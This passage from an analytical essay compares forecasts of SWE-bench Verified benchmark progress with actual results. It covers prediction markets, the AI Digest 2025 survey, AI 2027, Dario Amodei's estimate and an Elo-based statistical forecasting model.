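Much of this improvement would have happened without any forecasting skill. A forecast that the top score would not change would have been off by 9 points in February 2025, when the top score was o3's 71.7%, and by less than 4 points in late October, when it was 77.2%. Manifold's errors were a little over half as large both times. The Harvard students did worse than a forecast of no change, since they expected about 29 failures on the 500 tasks and the best system still had about 95.

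The differences between groups were also larger than the effect of time. The five early forecasters on Metaculus were more accurate than 51 Manifold traders were ten months later, and the two forecasts made within a week of each other in February were about eight points apart. These groups are too small to show that one site is better than the other, and the five early forecasters may just have been lucky.

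The ranges did better than the medians. Of the five middle ranges from Metaculus in this section, including the two for dates, three contained the result, and such ranges should contain it half the time. The range for full SWE-bench in 2024 missed by less than a tenth of a point, and only the students' range was badly wrong. Five forecasts on closely related questions are too few to show that Metaculus forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, but they give no sign of general overconfidence.

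Some traders noticed that progress had slowed. In early 2025, one commented on Manifold that scores had not improved for more than 30 days after the large gains of December. In the autumn, another wrote in *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* that scores had risen only from about 71% to about 74% since o3 and that a "magical 11% leap" in three months was implausible. That trader was right, since the score rose by about seven points and stayed below 85%.

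In August 2025, a trader in the same market noticed that a final score below 70% was still priced at 6%, although the leaderboard had shown 73.2% since May. Betting against that outcome was almost riskless, but it meant locking up 94 mana until the end of the year to gain 6. Low prices on Manifold can therefore overstate the chance of outcomes that traders know won't happen.

That second market also had a gap between the bands "70 - 84%" and "85% - 95%", so a score of 84.5% would have belonged to neither. The actual result was 80.9%, so the gap didn't matter. There was also little room to argue about parallel attempts, because the 80.2% that Anthropic had reported for Sonnet 4 in May was in the same band. Wide bands make a market easier to resolve but provide less information about what the traders expected.

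Another Manifold market, *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025*, covered only which company would lead at the end of 2025. Its creator accepted scores from the companies' official press releases, which removed most doubt about what counted. Eleven people traded, Anthropic's final price was 95%, and the market resolved to Anthropic on 31 January 2026. Like the closing median for 2024, that price is weak evidence of foresight, as Claude Opus 4.5 had been out since November.

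### Reaching 95% in 2026

Traders made the opposite error with the next milestone, expecting a 95% score too late. On 13 December 2025, the five traders in the Manifold market *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* put a 41% chance on 2026, and Manifold calculated an average expected date of 5 December 2027. The top score passed 95% on 9 June 2026, about 18 months earlier.

The traders' caution was reasonable given what they knew. Going from 80.9% to 95% requires a gain of 1.50 in log-odds. At the pace of 2025, this would have taken until early 2027 if we measure that year's progress among released models, or until the summer of 2028 if we measure from o3. The prices were in line with that trend, which Mythos Preview then exceeded by scoring 93.9%. In the discussion of *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a commenter who had been converting SWE-bench scores into estimates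 of task length said they had doubted that such a score was possible.

By 9 May 2026 the market had eight traders, and the price for 2026 had doubled to 82%. That still looks low, because the best score was about six tasks short of the threshold and nearly eight months of the year remained. The average expected date had moved to 10 December 2026, six months after the actual date. A small part of the remaining error came from averaging across all the years. Traders had left 1.2% on 2025, which was already over, and nearly 2% on each year from 2028 to 2032, and a few per cent on distant years makes the average date months later.

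The market's rules require confirmation from a peer-reviewed paper, the official leaderboard or "another credible source". A company's own announcement might not be enough, but Tech Jacks Solutions also lists a score of 95.00% for Fable 5 on the independent vals.ai leaderboard. That is exactly 475 of 500 tasks, and one more failure would have put the score below the threshold. Opus 5 cleared it by a wider margin in July, with 96.0%. All of these results give the same answer, 2026.

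Market creators have also become more careful about changes to the benchmark. Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?* had 18 traders and a price of 61% in May 2026. On 23 February, the day OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, its creator specified that the market would resolve NO if the benchmark was renamed or significantly updated, even if the model then reached 85% on the new version. Traders in the 2024 market on a 50% score had no such assurance. Under this rule, however, a NO could mean that the benchmark changed rather than that the model scored too low.

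Manifold's market *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* (2025) is still open. In May 2026, its 15 traders expected a top score of 86.2% on average, compared with an actual best of 43.6% in October 2025. They gave a 44% chance to a score of 90% or more. By July, the highest score Anthropic had reported was 80.3%, but the market will resolve based on Scale AI's official leaderboard, not developers' announcements.

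## What did the 421 respondents to the AI 2025 survey expect?

The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, about seven points above the actual 80.9%. Of the survey's 421 respondents, 378 answered the SWE-bench question. The survey drew many more people than the copies of that question on Metaculus and Manifold. Respondents also forecast scores on four other benchmarks, and the median forecast did not exceed the actual score on any of them.

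### Who took the survey?

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, created the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* with researchers from the AI Futures Project, the group that published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. There was a lot of debate at the time about whether AI progress was stalling, and AI Digest and the researchers invited people to record their predictions. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. About half of it was about benchmarks. The rest covered OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities, the revenue of three AI companies, and how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

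Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with the two organizers, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less, so about 15% of all respondents had more than five years.

Half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey defined this as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety, but the survey is not good evidence of what software engineers or AI researchers in general expected.

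The 421 responses may also not all be independent. A few well-known researchers, including the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, shared their forecasts, and AI Digest thinks some of their followers then took the survey. Those followers may have seen the researchers' forecasts before answering.

### The starting score changed during the survey

Respondents answered the question "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?" According to the accompanying notes, human annotators had checked the tasks for problems, and a typical software engineer would solve fewer than 100% of them. The notes originally listed the best score so far as 55.0%, from Amazon's Q Developer Agent. About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3's score of 71.7%, and the organizers updated their reference figures.

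Epoch AI read respondents' explanations and found that some people who made low forecasts seem to have reasoned from the old figure. An outdated starting point pulls forecasts down, so it can't explain why the median was too high. If everyone had started from 71.7%, the median would probably have been even further off.

The starting point also affects how large the error looks. From a starting score of 55%, respondents expected a gain of 33 points and the actual gain was 26. In log-odds, they expected about 1.4 times the actual progress. From 71.7%, they expected a gain of 16 points and the actual gain was 9. In log-odds, they expected about twice the actual progress.

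AI Digest later excluded the 71.7% score because it understood this to be pass@5, the best of five attempts per task. If so, it overstates what o3 could do in a single attempt. The difference is probably small, since the version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 69.1%.

Most respondents could have known about o3 when they made their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 413 people in the final ranking, of whom 275 made their forecasts after o3 was announced and 138 before.

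The announcement's effect on forecasts is clearest on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where o3 raised the top score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median made after it was about 10 points too high. Although neither group was especially accurate, the combined median of 40% was almost exactly right.

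The ranking suggests that knowing about o3 was an advantage. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project came 16th overall and 14th among people who forecast after o3 was announced, so only two of the top 16 forecast before the announcement. We would expect about five if knowing about o3 made no difference.

### One overestimate among five benchmarks

The organizers chose the five benchmarks for their relevance to AI research and development. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster. A score of 0 means the system did no better than the starting code, and a score of 1 means it matched a strong human solution. Scores can go above 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as updating a spreadsheet.

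| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Best score after o3, if changed | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks where the median forecast was too high. The median was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 20 points too low on Cybench, and almost 13 points too low on OSWorld. In log-odds, the SWE-bench error (0.55) was about as large as the OSWorld error (0.57) and about half the Cybench error (1.03).

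Some of the results in the table are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench result is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Cybench result covers 39 of the 40 tasks, and that Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39.

OSWorld is the hardest to interpret, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI also raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing its analysis. The forecasts were too low by either figure.

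Part of the Cybench error came from an outdated starting score. The organizers told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. A higher starting score would probably have raised the forecasts, but probably not enough to close the 20-point gap.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 146 people gave a valid range, and 87% of those ranges contained the actual score of 81%, which was seven points below the median forecast. On Cybench, only 70% of the ranges contained the result. The average share across the five benchmarks was about 81%, almost exactly the intended 80%. This suggests that the respondents were well calibrated, although those who gave a range may have been more careful than the rest.

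### Why did respondents expect a higher score?

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing. Those who expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified gave three main reasons, according to Epoch AI.

Some thought the tasks especially suited reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. People who made high forecasts for RE-Bench argued similarly, and added that its tasks give fast feedback.

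Others expected AI companies to optimize their models for the benchmark. Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a new model, and some people in the industry had the job of raising the score.

The remaining argument was that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Respondents who started from 72% therefore expected a score close to 90%, roughly where they thought the benchmark would saturate. But the standard S-curve is steepest at 50%. It is about four fifths as steep at 72%, and less than half as steep by 88%. The argument therefore supports fast progress from 72%, but gives less support for that pace continuing to near 90%.

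Expectations about companies' incentives had the opposite effect on the Cybench forecasts. Many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest that their model could carry out cyberattacks and would bring more scrutiny. The Cybench forecasts turned out too low, and the SWE-bench forecasts too high. Respondents may have given too much weight to what companies wanted to report and too little to the trend in scores, but two benchmarks are not much evidence for that.

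Epoch AI thinks all three arguments for a high SWE-bench score were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score wasn't closer to 90%. It doubts that faulty tasks capped scores at around 80%, since other analyses put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10%. Together, the models in Epoch AI's own tests solved 87% of the tasks, although no single model solved that many. The models may have failed some solvable tasks, or the result may have been partly chance. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of the miss.

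The 87% figure is also a reason to think the median forecast was ambitious. To score 88%, a single system would have had to solve slightly more problems than all the models in Epoch AI's tests had solved between them, although companies often got higher scores with their own scaffolds.

The AI Futures Project seems to have been more surprised by the result. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes progress on SWE-bench Verified as "surprisingly slow" and cites the survey's forecast of 88% as a similar miss. Epoch AI's conclusion is more convincing about AI progress in general. Lowering every forecast because of SWE-bench would have made the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld less accurate, since the median was already too low on both. For SWE-bench itself, the miss was large enough to suggest that the respondents had overestimated how quickly AI would solve the remaining tasks.

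### Did people with short timelines do worse?

People who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were not clearly less accurate. Epoch AI calculated an average accuracy score across the five benchmarks of −0.014 for the first group and +0.059 for the second, where higher is better. This gap is small compared with the range of individual scores on the leaderboard, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

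The gap is probably small partly because high forecasts were a disadvantage on SWE-bench Verified but an advantage on Cybench and OSWorld. Long timelines also don't always go with low benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize. Lifland's median date for human-level AI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark gains indicate progress toward such a system, and two people can disagree about that while making the same forecast for SWE-bench.

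The benchmark results do little to favor one arrival date for high-level machine intelligence over another, because respondents who expected it later forecast the benchmarks just as well as the others. The AI Futures Project notes that the median respondent expected it in 2030 and that the group was about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for that date.

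### How did the best-known forecasters do?

Cotra came third overall, although she made her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. But she underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $17 billion a year by December 2025, while the organizers' figure was about $30.5 billion. Cotra points out that people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be. The survey's median respondent also underestimated revenue, at $16 billion.

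Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth. He did worst relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench Verified, because he expected too much progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 41st, and Larsen both did worst on RE-Bench, where they also expected too much progress. According to the AI Futures Project, its staff did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median respondent expected. Lifland kept his place on the leaderboard anonymous because he was in charge of deciding the results and choosing the scoring method.

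Even respondents who forecast well overall could overestimate SWE-bench scores. Vollmer, for example, did better than about 97% of the people in the ranking but still forecast too high a score.

### What replaced SWE-bench in 2026?

The software engineering question in the 2026 edition is about how quickly AI "time horizons" are doubling, rather than about SWE-bench, as Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* shows. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research group METR estimates it from a set of mostly programming tasks.

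The organizers closed the new survey on 25 January 2026, about a month before OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores. The top score at that point was 80.9%, so respondents to a new question about Verified could have forecast at most 19 points of further progress. But because the organizers dropped that question, the survey has no forecast to compare with the jump to 93.9% in April.

To calculate the doubling time, the organizers take the models that set a new record in the previous 12 months. They then fit a straight line to the natural logarithm of the time horizon, plotted against release date:

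doubling time = ln(2) / slope of the line

When Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 in January, the longest time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, and her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. That is about a fivefold increase, or 2.3 doublings, at one doubling every 5.2 months. The survey's method could give a different doubling time for the same two endpoints, because the line also depends on the models released in between.

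A time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, but METR can only measure it with long enough tasks. Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. One Manifold trader also pointed out that METR had raised its figures for late 2025, which makes growth in 2026 look slower because it starts from a higher level.

The new edition also uses broader and harder tests. One question, copied in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, is about an index that combines 37 benchmarks, so no single benchmark can determine the result. For mathematics, the organizers switched to a harder tier of FrontierMath that Epoch AI added in summer 2025, according to Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*.

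About a month after making her new forecasts, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that those for software engineering were already "much too conservative". Traders on the Manifold copy of the doubling-time question also came to expect faster growth than her January forecast implied. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, they put a 53% chance on a doubling time of less than four months.

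## How did AI 2027 and other named predictions fare?

AI 2027 and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise much faster in 2025 than they did. Scores reached 85% seven months later than AI 2027 predicted, and they took about a year and a half to reach the 90% that Amodei expected within a year. Adam Khoja and Richard Ren made their forecast after that slow year. They gave an 85% chance that a score would exceed 90% by the end of August 2026, and Mythos Preview passed 90% in April.

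### 85% by mid-2025

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans at all tasks during 2027. The SWE-bench forecast is in a footnote to the first chapter, which describes coding agents that take instructions over workplace chat and make substantial code changes on their own. The footnote gives a score of 85% for "mid-2025 agents", with no range or probability. The benchmark forecasts for early 2026 cover Cybench, OSWorld and RE-Bench, but not SWE-bench.

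AI 2027's 85% may have been above its authors' median forecast for the SWE-bench score. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the scenario's timeline matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but that this median had moved later by publication. The team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. An AI 2027 author also commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a blog post about the early predictions, that the scenario was their best guess of the path if AI developed that quickly. Any gap between the 85% and their median was probably small, because the deadline was less than five months away and even a slower scenario would have started from the same models.

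The deadline was unclear. wingspan (2025), in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, treated 18 July as mid-2025 and found the best score was 75%, ten points below the forecast. Lifland replied that he had meant the end of August, two thirds of the way through the year. He admitted he had never made this clear and that the middle of the period was a natural reading. The extra six weeks made almost no difference, since GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August.

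The forecast was close to a simple extrapolation. The scenario's authors relied heavily on extending straight trend lines through 2025 and 2026, including those for benchmark scores. Aaron Staley, a commenter on wingspan's post, listed the single-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. Scores rose by about 3.5 points a month, and extending that trend gives about 83% at the end of August. Extending the trend from only the first three scores, the only ones available when AI 2027 came out, gives about 84%.

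Extrapolating the same three scores in log-odds gives about 80% at the end of August, so allowing for the ceiling at 100% would have removed nearly half of the error. The rest came from a real slowdown. Staley saw signs of one in July because Anthropic's larger Opus model did no better than Sonnet and OpenAI's coding model was barely ahead of o3. Staley took this to mean the remaining tasks were hard and doubted that any model would reach 85% by the end of August.

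### How does the pace multiplier work?

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For SWE-bench Verified, the project recorded a starting score of 72%, a forecast of 85% and an actual best of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Dividing the actual gain by the forecast gain gives a simple estimate of the pace:

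(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

By this measure, scores rose at about a fifth of the forecast speed, or 0.16 times the forecast speed when measured in log-odds. The project lists its individual results in a spreadsheet, and its own multiplier for SWE-bench may differ from this simple one.

SWE-bench was one of 15 quantitative predictions. The average multiplier across all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project thought this gave computing power too much weight, so it preferred to summarize each category of prediction first and then combine the categories. This gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method, which is the source of its headline figure of roughly 65%.

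The poor SWE-bench result explains only a small part of the shortfall. If its multiplier was 0.19, leaving it out would raise the simple average from 75% to about 79%. The project's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was also well behind the scenario, mainly because the project had since lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

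The project then adjusted the scenario's dates to the 65% pace. In AI 2027, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, and the step runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the step to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

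Doing the same with the SWE-bench figure alone would be a mistake. At a pace of 0.19, the 21 months become more than nine years, and automated coding would arrive in 2034. Even wingspan, who thought the scenario was running about half as fast as planned, moved self-improving AI only from 2027 to 2029. The project's later forecasts don't use SWE-bench as a guide to the pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines separate estimates based on how much AI speeds up coding, on AI companies' revenue and on time horizons, with the most weight on the first.

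### Which score was the starting point?

The 0.19 depends heavily on the starting score of 72%. That score matches o3's 71.7%, but o3 had not been released when AI 2027 came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available, scored 62.3% with a single attempt and 70.3% with parallel attempts. The best entry on the official leaderboard scored 65.4%.

Staley wished the scenario had specified its assumed top score. Reaching 85% in under five months requires a gain of about 23 points from the lowest of these scores and 13 from the highest, which are very different forecasts. The table pairs each starting score with a later score of the same kind, except in the last row, which follows the project's own grading.

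| Starting score | Later score | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.3%, single attempt | 74.5%, August | 22.7 | 12.2 | 0.54 |
| 65.4%, official leaderboard | 75.2%, July | 19.6 | 9.8 | 0.50 |
| 70.3%, parallel attempts | 80.2%, May | 14.7 | 9.9 | 0.67 |
| 72%, AI Futures Project | 74.5%, August | 13.0 | 2.5 | 0.19 |

In the first three rows, the pace is between half and two thirds of the forecast, near the project's overall figure. The last row is much lower because it compares an unreleased model's score, which AI Digest understood to be the best of five attempts, with a released model's single-attempt score. The project therefore graded itself more harshly than its critics did. If the forecasters did have 72% in mind in April 2025, it is a fair starting point for judging their reasoning but a poor one for measuring how fast models improved.

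Whatever the starting point, the forecast of 85% was about ten points higher than the best single-attempt score at the end of August.

### Did parallel attempts count?

The footnote in AI 2027 doesn't specify whether an agent can make several attempts at each task. If several attempts are allowed, Claude Sonnet 4 had already reached 80.2% in May 2025, and the forecast was off by about five points instead of ten.

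*Checking in on AI-2027*, from October 2025, makes the most favorable case for the forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had just scored 82% with parallel attempts, three points short of the predicted 85% and a month after the deadline, so the post called the scenario late by "weeks, not months". Its author argued in the comments that a benchmark measures what a system can do, whatever the cost, and that before 2025 no amount of money would have bought such a score. The author also thought a delay of about 25% was small for a forecast of exponential progress. If the delay continued at that rate, events the scenario placed in January 2027 would happen around June.

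A critic in the comments objected that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many attempts it used, so the attempts might have cost more than paying a person to do the work. Anthropic's method for choosing among patches might also fail on projects outside the benchmark. The critic's best argument was that if parallel attempts count at the end, they should also count at the start, which makes the starting score 70.3%. On that basis, the scenario forecast a gain of about three points a month, while the actual gain was about two. Progress had also slowed to only 1.8 points in the four months since May, and at that rate 85% was nearly seven months away.

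The critic had the stronger argument. Counting parallel attempts is defensible, because the forecast was about coding agents and set no limit on their methods, but the resulting scores of 80.2% and 82% are both below the forecast 85%. Anyone who called the delay a matter of weeks was assuming that the last three points would come quickly.

AI 2027 predicted that the top SWE-bench score would reach 85% just under five months after publication, but it took a year and four days. Mythos Preview was the first model to pass that mark, on 7 April 2026. A critic's estimate of late April 2026 was only a few weeks late, although the score got there in a single jump rather than by rising half a point a month. In July 2025, wingspan had suggested that the scenario's benchmark milestones might take six months instead of three, which was also too optimistic for SWE-bench.

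At least one small group published forecasts comparable to AI 2027's, although the defender complained that nobody else had and that this made it hard to tell whether the scenario had done well. These Metaculus forecasters had a median date of late July 2025 for a score of 75%, ten points below what the scenario predicted for almost the same time. Their forecast was much closer to the single-attempt results.

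Another commenter doubted that the mid-2025 predictions were much of a test, because AI 2027 made them only a few months ahead and even a committed sceptic of the scenario would probably not have missed by much more. This is a fair objection to using near misses in 2025 as support for the scenario's claims about 2027, and it applies equally to critics who treat the misses as a refutation. Lifland agreed that the early results should move people toward slightly longer timelines, but thought wingspan was reading too much into a few data points.

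### A different grade in April 2026

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions before Mythos Preview came out, and that model alone greatly changes the SWE-bench grade. The table compares the top single-attempt score with a hypothetical path that starts at 72% on 3 April 2025, rises at a constant rate in log-odds to 85% on 31 August, and continues at that rate into 2026. The pace is the actual gain in log-odds divided by the gain on the path.

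| Date | Actual top score | Score on the path | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 74.5% | 85.0% | 0.16 |
| 24 November 2025 | 80.9% | 89.9% | 0.40 |
| 6 April 2026 | 80.9% | 94.7% | 0.26 |
| 7 April 2026 | 93.9% | 94.7% | 0.92 |

Overnight, the estimated pace rose from about a quarter of the scenario's to more than nine tenths. The 0.92 doesn't vindicate the original forecast, because AI 2027 contains no such path for 2026 and scores this close to the ceiling depend partly on how many tasks are faulty. The 0.16 was also a weak basis for a claim about long-run progress, because when scores stay flat for months and then jump by 13 points, the multiplier depends mostly on the day someone calculates it.

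### Amodei's 90% within a year

Dario Amodei made an even bolder forecast a few months before AI 2027. In a late-2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he said that models had gone from 3% to 50% on SWE-bench in ten months and would "probably be at 90%" in another year. He added that he didn't know and that it "might even be less than that". Later he guessed that scores would be at least 90% in another ten months.

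Ten months after Anthropic's 49% result of October 2024, the top single-attempt score was 74.9%. In November 2025, about a year after the interview, it was 80.9%. A model from Anthropic, Amodei's company, first reached 90% more than 17 months after the October 2024 result.

His figures also mixed two sets of tasks, which made progress in 2024 look faster than it was. The 50% was on SWE-bench Verified, but the 3% must refer to full SWE-bench, because Verified didn't exist at the start of 2024. Without this error, the forecast would still have been too high. On the full set alone, the top score rose from about 3% to 29.4% during 2024, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. The same gain from 50% would have led to about 93% a year later, but the actual gain on Verified over that year was only about half as large.

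Amodei allowed for some slowing, describing progress as an S-curve that would soon flatten because scores can't exceed 100%. A straight line from 3% through 50% would have reached 97% after another ten months. He also complained in advance about people who would quote his numbers without the caveats. These were spoken guesses, and it would be unfair to judge them as strictly as a published forecast. Still, he was further off than the survey's median respondent, who expected 88% by the end of 2025, even though the head of a leading AI company presumably knows more than most forecasters about models in development.

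### Ren and Khoja's 85% chance

On 30 December 2025, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 85% chance in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* that a frontier AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. The top score when they made the prediction was 80.9%. The prediction has the earliest deadline in a long list and belongs to a group meant to illustrate that AI progress would not hit a "wall".

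Mythos Preview passed 90% almost five months before the question's deadline. Its limited release didn't disqualify it, because the question didn't require general access. Fable 5 would have met such a requirement in June anyway.

The forecast was more confident than the trend alone justified. Going from 80.9% to 90% takes a gain of 0.75 in log-odds. Scores would have reached 90% around June 2026, two months before the deadline, at the pace of released models over the previous year, but not until spring 2027 at the slower pace measured from o3's announcement. A forecaster who gave an 85% chance therefore had to trust the faster trend or expect progress to speed up.

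Ren and Khoja's 85% forecast earned a good Brier score of (1 − 0.85)², or about 0.02. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, and if 90% had come in September, theirs would have scored 0.72. One correct prediction can't show whether 85% was the right level of confidence, since a 99% forecast would have scored even better.

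## How well did a statistical model of agent progress do?

A statistical model published in February 2025 predicted that the first score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified would come around March 2026. Mythos Preview passed 90% on 7 April 2026. Metaculus forecasters, asked about the same threshold also in February 2025, predicted a date more than six months too early. The model did much worse on agents with simple scaffolds. It predicted they would score 54% in January 2026, when they were already scoring about 75%.

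Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

### From a release date to a score

The model uses a straight line to predict the best chatbots' rating on a given date, then a curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score.

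The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A 100-point lead implies that voters will prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

For the first step, the researchers fitted a line to ratings by release date:

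Elo = a + b × t

Here t is the release date in years and b is the number of points gained per year. The second step uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (Elo − m)))

The constant m is the rating at which a model solves half the tasks, and k sets the curve's steepness. The researchers fixed the ceiling at 100% instead of estimating it. In log-odds, the sigmoid becomes a straight line, k × (Elo − m), so the method assumes log-odds rise at a steady rate.

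Two AI models from the paper's data are enough for a rough version. GPT-3.5, which the researchers date to March 2022, had a rating of 1106 and solved 5% of the tasks in their scaffold. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a rating of 1335 and solved 34.2%. That is a gain of 229 points in 2.76 years, or 83 a year, which leads to a rating of about 1421 at the start of 2026. The sigmoid that passes through both models has k = 0.01 and m = 1400, so:

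score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.01 × (1421 − 1400))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21)) ≈ 55%

These coefficients are only illustrative, because the researchers fitted theirs to more models. The answer is still almost the same as their published 54%.

With just two models, the Elo rating makes no difference, because a line through their log-odds against release date would give the same 55%. The rating is useful because many more AI models have an Elo rating than a SWE-bench score, so the researchers could estimate the general pace of progress from a larger sample.

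The drawback is that the ratings come from people voting on chat responses, who aren't judging whether a model can repair software. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost identical ratings, 1285 and 1284, but solved 20.6% and 33.1% of the tasks. GPT-4o mini was rated only 11 points below GPT-4o but solved 7.8%. A curve fitted to such scattered points estimates the score of a typical model with a given rating. The top score belongs to a model that is unusually good at code, so we might expect the method to underestimate the top score somewhat.

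### Six methods and a backtest

The researchers compared six ways of making the forecast. Two used a sigmoid to predict the benchmark score directly from either the release date or the amount of computation used in training. The other four first used one of those inputs to predict a general measure of ability, either the Elo rating or "PC-1", a number that summarises a model's results on several benchmarks. According to Apollo Research's summary of the paper, PC-1 captures around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

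Training computation needed a correction. Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient, so the raw amount of computation exaggerates how capable those models are. The researchers therefore used a standard formula for a model's expected error at predicting text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They worked out which combination of N and D would give the same L with the least computation, and used that amount of computation, 6 × N × D. This is sensible, but it requires figures that leading companies rarely publish.

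The researchers backtested the six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The method that predicts Elo from release date, and then benchmark score from Elo, had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for the best method. The researchers reasonably chose the Elo method anyway, partly because release dates and Elo ratings are public for the leading models.

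However, the backtest only weakly supports the forecasts themselves. Its six benchmarks cover exam questions, mathematics problems, reasoning puzzles and instruction-following, and none tests agents. All 38 models came out between March 2023 and September 2024, so it covered only short-range predictions, while the published forecasts looked one to three years ahead. The models were also all open, with ratings of at most 1259, well below o1's 1335.

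### The forecasts and the results

The researchers made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. For the low level, they ran 17 models in their own scaffold, which let each model run commands and edit files on a Linux machine. They prompted each model to find the fault, fix it, write a new test, run the tests and submit. They put little effort into improving this setup. For the high level, they fitted the curve to the best publicly reported scores.

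| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026, high elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Score in January 2026, simple scaffold | 54% | 74% to 77% | 20 to 23 points too low |
| Date of 90%, high elicitation | Around March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | About a month too early |
| Date of 90%, simple scaffold | January 2028 | June or July 2026 | About 18 months too late |

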